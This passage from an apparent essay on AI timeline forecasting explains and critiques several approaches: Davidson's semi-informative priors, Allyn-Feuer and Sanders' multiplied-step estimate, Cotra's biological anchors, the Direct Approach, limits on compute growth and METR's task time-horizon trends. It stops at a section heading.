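Counting trials in calendar years gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, although far more people were working on AI in 2020, with far better computers. Davidson therefore also defines a trial in two other ways. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. American research effort as a whole has grown by about 4.3% a year, which would produce about four trials annually. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, which produces more than ten. Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year gets the same forecast as it would from calendar years. AI's faster growth then raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. With the same settings, the estimate for the nine years to the end of 2035 is about 4.5% instead of 2.4%.

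In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the training compute of the largest AI system so far. This version has to convert research into an equivalent amount of compute. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. His central estimate for 2036 is 15%, with a range from 2% to 25%. Part of the increase comes from giving half the weight to versions that ignore failures from before computers approached the power of the brain.

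Davidson gives each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other inputs he finds plausible. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% estimate falls to 4.6%.

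AGI in this sense did not arrive by then, so the lower figure now applies. But the drop shows the method's main weakness, which is that it ignores how close the best systems are to AGI. Between 2020 and 2025 AI went from GPT-3 to agents that could do long programming tasks, yet Davidson's isolated observer would have recorded only five more failures. Davidson warned in 2021 that this weakness made the near-term results too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but as of 2026 it probably makes them too low.

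A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" of building AGI is not a clear-cut event that could have a sensible probability. Davidson defends the formula as a way of spreading probability over the total time or effort AGI might require, and one can judge that spread directly without believing in literal trials. This defence works for the mathematics, but a reader still has to decide whether it was reasonable in 1956 to give AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years, and the historical record gives only loose guidance.

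In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky uses the result only as evidence about the burden of proof. He argues that the field is young and investment in it is rising fast, so it should not be too surprising if transformative AI arrives soon.

### Multiplying the necessary steps

Davidson also tried dividing AGI into several independent parts that must all succeed. This raised his calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts, and to 6.9% with a hundred. He kept the chance of success within the first century fixed, so the division only moved probability from the early decades to later ones. He also assumed nothing about how many parts remained unfinished in 2020, so there might have been only one.

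Forecasters get a very different answer when they list the remaining steps and give each a probability. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They named ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
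| People invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent good, cheap robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electrical power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
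| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the probabilities of avoiding the five kinds of derailment multiply to about 38%. A war counts as derailment only if it delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, so the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war includes cases where a war happens but doesn't cause that delay.

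Much of the pessimism comes from the definition, which requires transformative AGI to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. An AI scientist that surpassed every human but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify, and neither would a cheap system that did most office jobs well and the rest badly. Either might be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Sanders wrote that he and his co-author would have given higher odds for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled world output.

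The estimate depends heavily on how TAI is defined. Removing the requirement for robots raises the product from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Removing the cost limit as well brings it to about 4%, and also removing the expansion of chips and power brings it to about 9%. This calculation is crude, because a real forecast for a looser threshold would change the other numbers too, but most of the gap between "under 1%" and "about one in ten" comes from three requirements that some definitions of TAI don't include.

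### Where the chain can break

Multiplying probabilities is valid even when steps depend on each other, provided that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance of success overall. If they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. If the second has a 90% chance whenever the first succeeds, both succeed 45% of the time. Across ten steps, small errors of this kind can change the answer by a large factor.

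Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to adjust for this. For example, they gave 46% to the expansion of chips and power because they thought it far more likely in a world already close to AGI. Critics in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their paper thought some of the adjustments were too small. The 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war depended heavily on the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is concentrated. But if chip production has expanded massively, Taiwan probably matters less. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might rely too much on today's distribution of factories.

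The steps may also not be necessary, because progress on algorithms or chips can make up for a shortfall in the other. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and symmetrically distributed, the true chance is 50%, but the method gives 1 in 32. Sanders replied that the paper used conditional probabilities and considered a wide range of computing needs. That answers part of the objection, but the method still gives AGI no chance in cases where a failed step would only delay it.

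The 16% for the cost step relied on a contested estimate of how much computation the brain does. The same critic argued that if this estimate were right, human-level vision would require vastly larger systems than the ones that already matched people on many visual tasks. Sanders said that he could easily accept a brain estimate 10 to 100 times lower, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step and raise the total to about 0.7% to 0.9%.

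Routes missing from the list could matter more. AI that automates research might invent the cheaper chips and better robots that the other steps require, even if it is itself expensive and unevenly capable. Another commenter proposed a calculation in which an international race, scientific breakthroughs by a costly superintelligence or a boom in investment could each still lead to transformative AI by 2035. Giving each of the three a 5% chance raises the total from 0.4% to 14.2%. With 1% each, the total is about 3%. Sanders conceded that including such routes was "very reasonable".

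The three 5% figures are guesses, so there is little reason to believe 14.2% either. The commenter also admitted that if the world is decades behind schedule, a boom may not make up the time. Still, a forecast of 0.4% requires great confidence that the list is complete, and nobody knows enough about how technology will develop over twenty years to justify that confidence. Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. He expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit the benefit of extra research labour.

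Long lists also push the final estimate towards zero, even when every step looks likely. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders averaged about 58% per step and would have needed 79% to reach a final estimate of 10%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and forgetting the other ways it could happen. A well-known example is Nate Silver's "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won.

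One contributor to the same discussion thought it premature to call the method a fallacy based on two examples, one of them still unresolved. Businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and their predictions are fairly accurate. However, they can estimate each probability from thousands of customers, and no comparable data exist for the development of AGI.

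### What evidence from 2026 can settle

The algorithms step is the easiest to reassess. In 2023, Sanders thought the necessary algorithms clearly did not exist. Now that OpenAI has an automated research intern, the 60% estimate for this step looks low. Tests of how wide a range of tasks AI can do, and how long those tasks can be, can change the estimate further, though tests done entirely on a computer are weaker evidence about jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

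One can check the cost step by dividing the price of a finished piece of AI work by the hours a person would need to do it. One commenter noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. But the definition requires low cost on *nearly all* tasks, so the useful measurements are of tasks where AI is slow, unreliable or needs constant supervision.

Learning speed is harder to judge. Sanders' main example was driving, which AI was learning more slowly than teenagers do because simulations were imperfect and real mistakes were expensive. The number of real-world miles a driving system needs before it can handle a new city would therefore be good evidence of learning speed. For robots, Sanders suggested looking at whether companies hire people to operate them remotely. Many people would do this for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hired them, which suggested that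 the robots' bodies were inadequate even with a human in control. If remotely operated robots became common, the 60% estimate for robots should rise.

Orders for chip-making equipment and plans for power stations show roughly how much capacity could exist in a few years, but not whether it will be enough, which depends on the algorithms. The derailment steps can mostly be checked only as time passes. If the 30% risk of derailment by war is spread evenly from mid-2023 to the end of 2043, three and a half years without such a derailment raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to only about 74%.

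Even generous revisions leave the product low. In an invented example, raising the probabilities for algorithms to 95%, learning to 70% and cost to 50%, while leaving the others unchanged, gives a product of about 3.5%, nearly nine times the original. Someone who finds that implausibly low has reason to question the list of conditions as well as the probabilities.

### Moving the starting point

Davidson presents his result as a starting point that other evidence should change. Bayes' rule does this by converting the probability into odds and multiplying them by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2035 than if it does not. Suppose, as an invented example, that the progress up to 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035. The updated probability still depends on the starting point. The 2.4% from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 becomes 20%, while Laplace's 11% becomes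 56%. If the progress is a hundred times as likely, the results are 71% and 93%.

Only strong evidence can therefore overcome a sceptical starting point. Anyone who starts from the researcher or compute version has already included the growth of those inputs, so they should update only on what the resulting systems can do, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

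## Estimates from the computing power a transformative system would need

Compute models use information about current systems, which base rates leave out. If AI improves predictably as developers train it with more compute, the remaining distance to TAI is the factor by which training compute still has to grow.

The forecaster first estimates a requirement *R*, the training compute that would be enough for TAI using the algorithms of a fixed year, such as 2020. The next step is to forecast the effective compute that a leading developer can afford each year:

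effective compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × operations per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the fixed year

TAI becomes affordable in the first year when this product exceeds *R*. Since nobody knows *R*, forecasters give it a probability distribution. The chance of TAI by a given year is then the probability that *R* is below the computing power a developer can afford that year.

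### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, announced the best-known forecast of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to TAI once many copies of it were running. Epoch AI's guide to the report calls the result a soft upper bound on the date, because training one giant model is a brute-force approach and a cleverer method could produce TAI sooner.

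Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. The question has several reasonable answers, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the median computing requirement for each anchor, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
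|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
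| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor started at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised it and gave it little weight, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The anchor also implied that a system trained with about as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

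The three neural network anchors need more explanation. They assume that a transformative model would perform about as many operations per *subjective second* as the brain, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, follows from the ratio typical of existing networks. Scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size and data, then give the number of training examples. The last input is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Multiplying these together gives the requirement:

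training compute = operations per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

The largest source of uncertainty Cotra identified was horizon length, which is how long a task takes to give feedback. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost immediately, while running a company might take months to give feedback on each example. The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, because natural selection acts on the results of whole lifetimes.

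Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025 and then more slowly, doubling every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra also expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years. Combining these forecasts with the anchors gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, about 15% by 2036, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

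### One calculation from start to finish

As an invented example, suppose a transformative model performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 10¹³ training examples of 1,000 subjective seconds each. Training it would take 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 10³, or 10³² FLOP, with 2020 algorithms.

A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run at the end of 2025, at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, gets 10²⁷ FLOP. Algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, so the run equals 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, four orders of magnitude short of the 10³² FLOP that a transformative system is assumed to need.

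Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would grow by a factor of 1.41 a year, and operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.32 each. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. At that rate, growth of four orders of magnitude takes ten years, and the developer can afford the model at the end of 2035. If effective compute grows tenfold a year instead, it takes four years, and the developer can afford the model at the end of 2029.

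If the requirement were a hundred times larger, meeting it would take five more years at the slow rate but only two more at the fast one. A large error in the requirement therefore shifts the estimated date less when compute grows quickly.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Cotra's growth rates followed fixed trends, regardless of what AI could already do. In Davidson's model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), they depend on what AI can already do. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

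Davidson made two major changes. In his model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on research spending, which rises as AI becomes more useful, and AI does some of the research before it can do all of it. He estimated that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10,000 times less. The model fills in the stages between these two points.

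Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks across the economy, it would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, speeding up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the work, and in his simulations automation shortens the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

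Even with its detailed economics, the model can produce dates fifteen years apart, depending largely on the computing requirement, which nobody has measured. In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, narrowed the gap between 20% and 100% automation to a factor of 100, and doubled the returns to software research. The model then reached runaway progress in mid-2028.

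### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, propose a way to estimate the requirement without reference to the brain. They criticise Cotra's model because its requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude and because it predicts no intermediate milestones to test it against. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much training a language model would need before an expert could not tell its work from a human's.

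The method starts from a scaling law for a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The rest is the model's excess loss, which equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets for telling the model's text from human text.

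Suppose the excess loss is 0.02 per token. A judge who starts at even odds and wants 90% confidence needs odds of nine to one. That requires ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, which take roughly 100 tokens to accumulate. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so the method multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, an expert would need about 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper. If the model can produce a whole paper before an expert spots the difference, Barnett and Besiroglu infer that it is at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

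The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach a given excess loss. With the central values that Epoch AI uses in its forecast (*A* = 306, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), reaching an excess loss of 0.02 takes about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Making the indistinguishable text ten times longer requires a tenth of the excess loss, and therefore about three million times as much compute.

Epoch AI combined a distribution of such requirements with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, and obtained a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Imitation is only one way to reach human ability, so the requirement is a soft upper bound, and Epoch AI adjusted it downwards, for example from 10³² to 10³⁰ FLOP. It set this adjustment, the slowdown factor and the required length of text largely by judgement, using an internal poll for the last two. Epoch AI warned that the output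 was not its authors' overall view. Another Epoch AI publication, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, argues for a much lower probability of 47% by 2043.

A model's ability to imitate human work is better evidence that it can do routine work than that it can make discoveries. A model could write papers that look like typical ones without finding anything new, since most papers are not breakthroughs. But AI can be very good at a task without resembling a person, as Go programs have shown.

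### How the forecasts compare with what happened

The next table compares the annual growth that Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 with recent measurements. Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The figure for algorithms is an Epoch AI estimate that Astral Codex Ten reports.

| Input | Cotra's assumption after 2025 | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
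| Spending on a frontier training run | 1.4 times a year | 3.5 times |
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Training compute (product of the two) | 1.9 times | 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | about 2.5 times | 11 to 15 times |

The lower figure for effective compute comes from Astral Codex Ten, which uses growth in training compute by a factor of 3.6 a year and includes projections for the next few years. The higher figure comes from multiplying the current rates in the table. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, which is hard to reconcile with the assumptions above unless it includes the rapid increase Cotra expected before 2025.

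All the assumed rates were too slow. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress and considers the spending forecast close. The latest figures suggest that the spending forecast was just as far off, because the slowdown Cotra expected after 2025 has not happened. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

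Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Her main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. She assumed slower progress than the study had found, because she expected a transformative task to be harder to optimise for than a simple benchmark. Later research instead found faster gains on hard tasks, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on simple ones.

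Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model with a public estimate. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the Grok 4 run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors. Grok 4 did not transform the world, so that anchor was probably too low.

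Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model in 2025, the date of full automation moved to 2030. Faster growth moved it from about 2040 to late 2034 in the model's central run. The rest of the change came from cutting the computing requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox based that cut on a judgement that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024.

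In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast to a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She did so mainly because she had changed the threshold. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but came to think that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing power in 2020 as she had assumed.

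### How long training compute can keep growing

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely, and several limits could start to matter before 2035.

**Chips.** The leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. These sales figures reflect any shortage of memory, since AI processors cannot work without it.

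Epoch AI expects annual investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP. Once the leading companies have taken up the spare supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if investment more than doubled annually, even with cheaper chips. From $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $16 trillion in 2031, about half of America's current GDP, and only an economy that AI was already transforming could pay for that.

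The largest data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects to exceed ten in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the construction already under way gives a fair idea of how much computing power will be available in 2028. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Meta plans one with the power of 3.7 million by January 2028. This is below the recent trend, in which the record doubles every seven months and would reach about six million by then.

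Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Companies can't keep extending them, because at some point it is better to wait and start later with newer chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that this limit could slow compute growth after 2027, unless developers make up for it by using more chips at once.

**Data.** This is the hardest of these limits to put a date on. Davidson left data out of his model and called the omission a significant limitation. The scaling law behind the Direct Approach's requirement of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP also implies training on about 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, some 15,000 times as many as developers used to train Chinchilla, the model from the original study. Human writing is unlikely to supply that much useful text. Developers would have to rely on other kinds of data, text written by AI, or tasks that a computer can mark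 automatically, and the old scaling law may not apply to these.

Limits on money and chip supply therefore make a slowdown in the growth of compute likely around 2030, unless AI has begun to raise economic growth sharply. In 2025 Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* also expected this slowdown to start in about four years. AI would still progress, since companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still find better algorithms.

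### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

A rough calculation of the effect starts from 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in mid-2025, the estimate for Grok 4 at 2020 efficiency, and assumes tenfold growth a year until the end of 2029. After that, effective compute either keeps growing tenfold a year or slows to about threefold (half as many orders of magnitude a year) or 1.8-fold (a quarter as many). If budgets stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would give about 1.5-fold growth a year, so the threefold case would still need algorithms to double in efficiency every year.

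| Requirement | Tenfold growth throughout | Threefold from 2030 | 1.8-fold from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³² | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |
| Genome, 10³³ | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2033 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁷ | Mid-2033 | End of 2036 | End of 2043 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | Mid-2037 | End of 2044 | End of 2059 |

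The following estimates treat each anchor as a single point and spread the lifetime anchor's 5% weight over the others. With tenfold growth throughout, the anchors that developers can afford by the end of 2035 have 79% of the weight. With either slowdown they have 58%, because the long-horizon anchor moves beyond 2035. Both figures are far above Cotra's original 15% by 2036. They are probably too high as forecasts of TAI, since they assume that a developer will succeed as soon as it can afford the compute, with no regulation or practical problem getting in the way. Cotra made the same criticism of her model's near-term probabilities.

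The chance of TAI arriving is concentrated in the years when compute grows fastest. If TAI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s and growth has slowed, each later year adds much less to the cumulative probability.

### Objections to compute models

Yudkowsky argued that we can infer little about AI from the anchors because brains and computers use computation so differently. He also expected researchers to discover a new approach well before 2050 that would make the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but thinks the method is still useful for setting rough limits on the date. Astral Codex Ten adds that a single anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same result as the full set. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described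 has replaced deep learning yet, although he was right that 2050 was too late.

The defence based on limits is reasonable, but the range is wide. The slowdown table shows that the choice between a medium and a long horizon matters little while growth is fast, but can make a difference of ten years once growth slows. Evidence from current systems favours the shorter horizons. Developers first train language models to predict the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, yet the models can go on to complete tasks that take people many hours. This evidence is not decisive, because the models also learn from longer tasks later in training.

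The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, but accepts the broader point that one or two poorly researched numbers can determine the answer. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This criticism is strong because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider most likely, and a range for algorithmic progress would have made them look much more plausible.

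Others doubt that compute is the main bottleneck. Supporters of the method point out that many of the ideas behind modern AI are decades old and only worked well once researchers had enough computing power. Training compute also grew far more than algorithmic efficiency in the decade before Cotra's report. Algorithms' share of progress has since grown. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

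The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also supports the doubters. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Forecasters can count the improvement as algorithmic progress in a compute model afterwards, but the trends in Cotra's report gave no reason to expect it in 2024.

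## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

Compute models start from the resources developers put into AI and have to assume how much ability those resources will produce. Forecasters can avoid that assumption by measuring what AI can already do and extending the trend. The best-known such trend is in time horizons, a measure METR introduced in March 2025. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, regardless of how long the model takes.

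### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe the method. They began with 170 tasks in three sets:

- 66 single steps from a programmer's work, which take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files
- 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from a minute to about 30 hours
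- 7 machine-learning research problems, which take eight hours each

In the middle set, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour.

To measure how long the longer tasks take people, METR used professionals with an average of about five years' experience and offered them bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff did the shortest ones. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable success. For the research problems, they fixed the time at about eight hours and used people's average score as the pass mark.

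Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as an agent with the same tools that the people had. A program scores the attempts, and METR counts each one as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and METR fits *h* and β to the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

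Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. On a four-hour task, the odds would be about one to four, a 20% chance.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This was true in this collection, where the correlation between the models' average success and the logarithm of human time was −0.91.

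### The series so far

METR has changed the tasks twice since then. In January 2026 METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and revisions fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by a trick. This version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

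The first four rows of the table come from METR's January release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
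| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Wide, near the limit of the tasks |
| Leading public models, new tasks | Measured November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | – |

METR cautioned that measurements as high as Mythos Preview's are noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The step from 16 to 27 hours in half a year isn't good evidence of a slowdown, even though it looks small, because METR measured the two figures on different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the series can also lag behind the best public model, because METR lacks the capacity to measure every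 release.

METR estimates the rate of growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. Version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days, just over four months, for models released since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues give the latest figure, about 3.6 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of ten if it doubles every 3.6 months.

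The speed-up is probably real, but some of it comes from the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Version 1.1 also gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, so the 3.6 months (about 110 days) that METR found in November does not indicate further acceleration during 2026.

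As a rough check using only the end points, going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a forecast from early 2026 of 24 hours by the end of the year, which the forecaster soon considered too cautious.

### Extending the trend from 27 hours

The number of doublings between today's horizon of 27 hours and a longer one is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A work-month of about 167 hours is log₂(167/27), or 2.6, doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, and ten work-years are 9.5. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching these horizons would take about 9, 22 and 34 months.

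| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each | Slowest doubling time that still arrives by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 | About 42 months |
| One work-year | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 | About 17.5 months |
| Ten work-years | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 | About 11.5 months |

A little over 109 months separate METR's November report from the end of 2035. AI would fail to reach even the ten-year task by then only if the doubling time averaged more than about 11.5 months, which is over three times the current figure and well above the seven months of the older trend. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach the work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current pace, AI would reach it more than a year before the start of that window.

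These dates are for when AI can complete tasks of a given length, and getting from them to a date for TAI takes several more steps. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this criticism in 2025, when many readers took the original study to mean that AGI would arrive within five years.

### Which length would be enough

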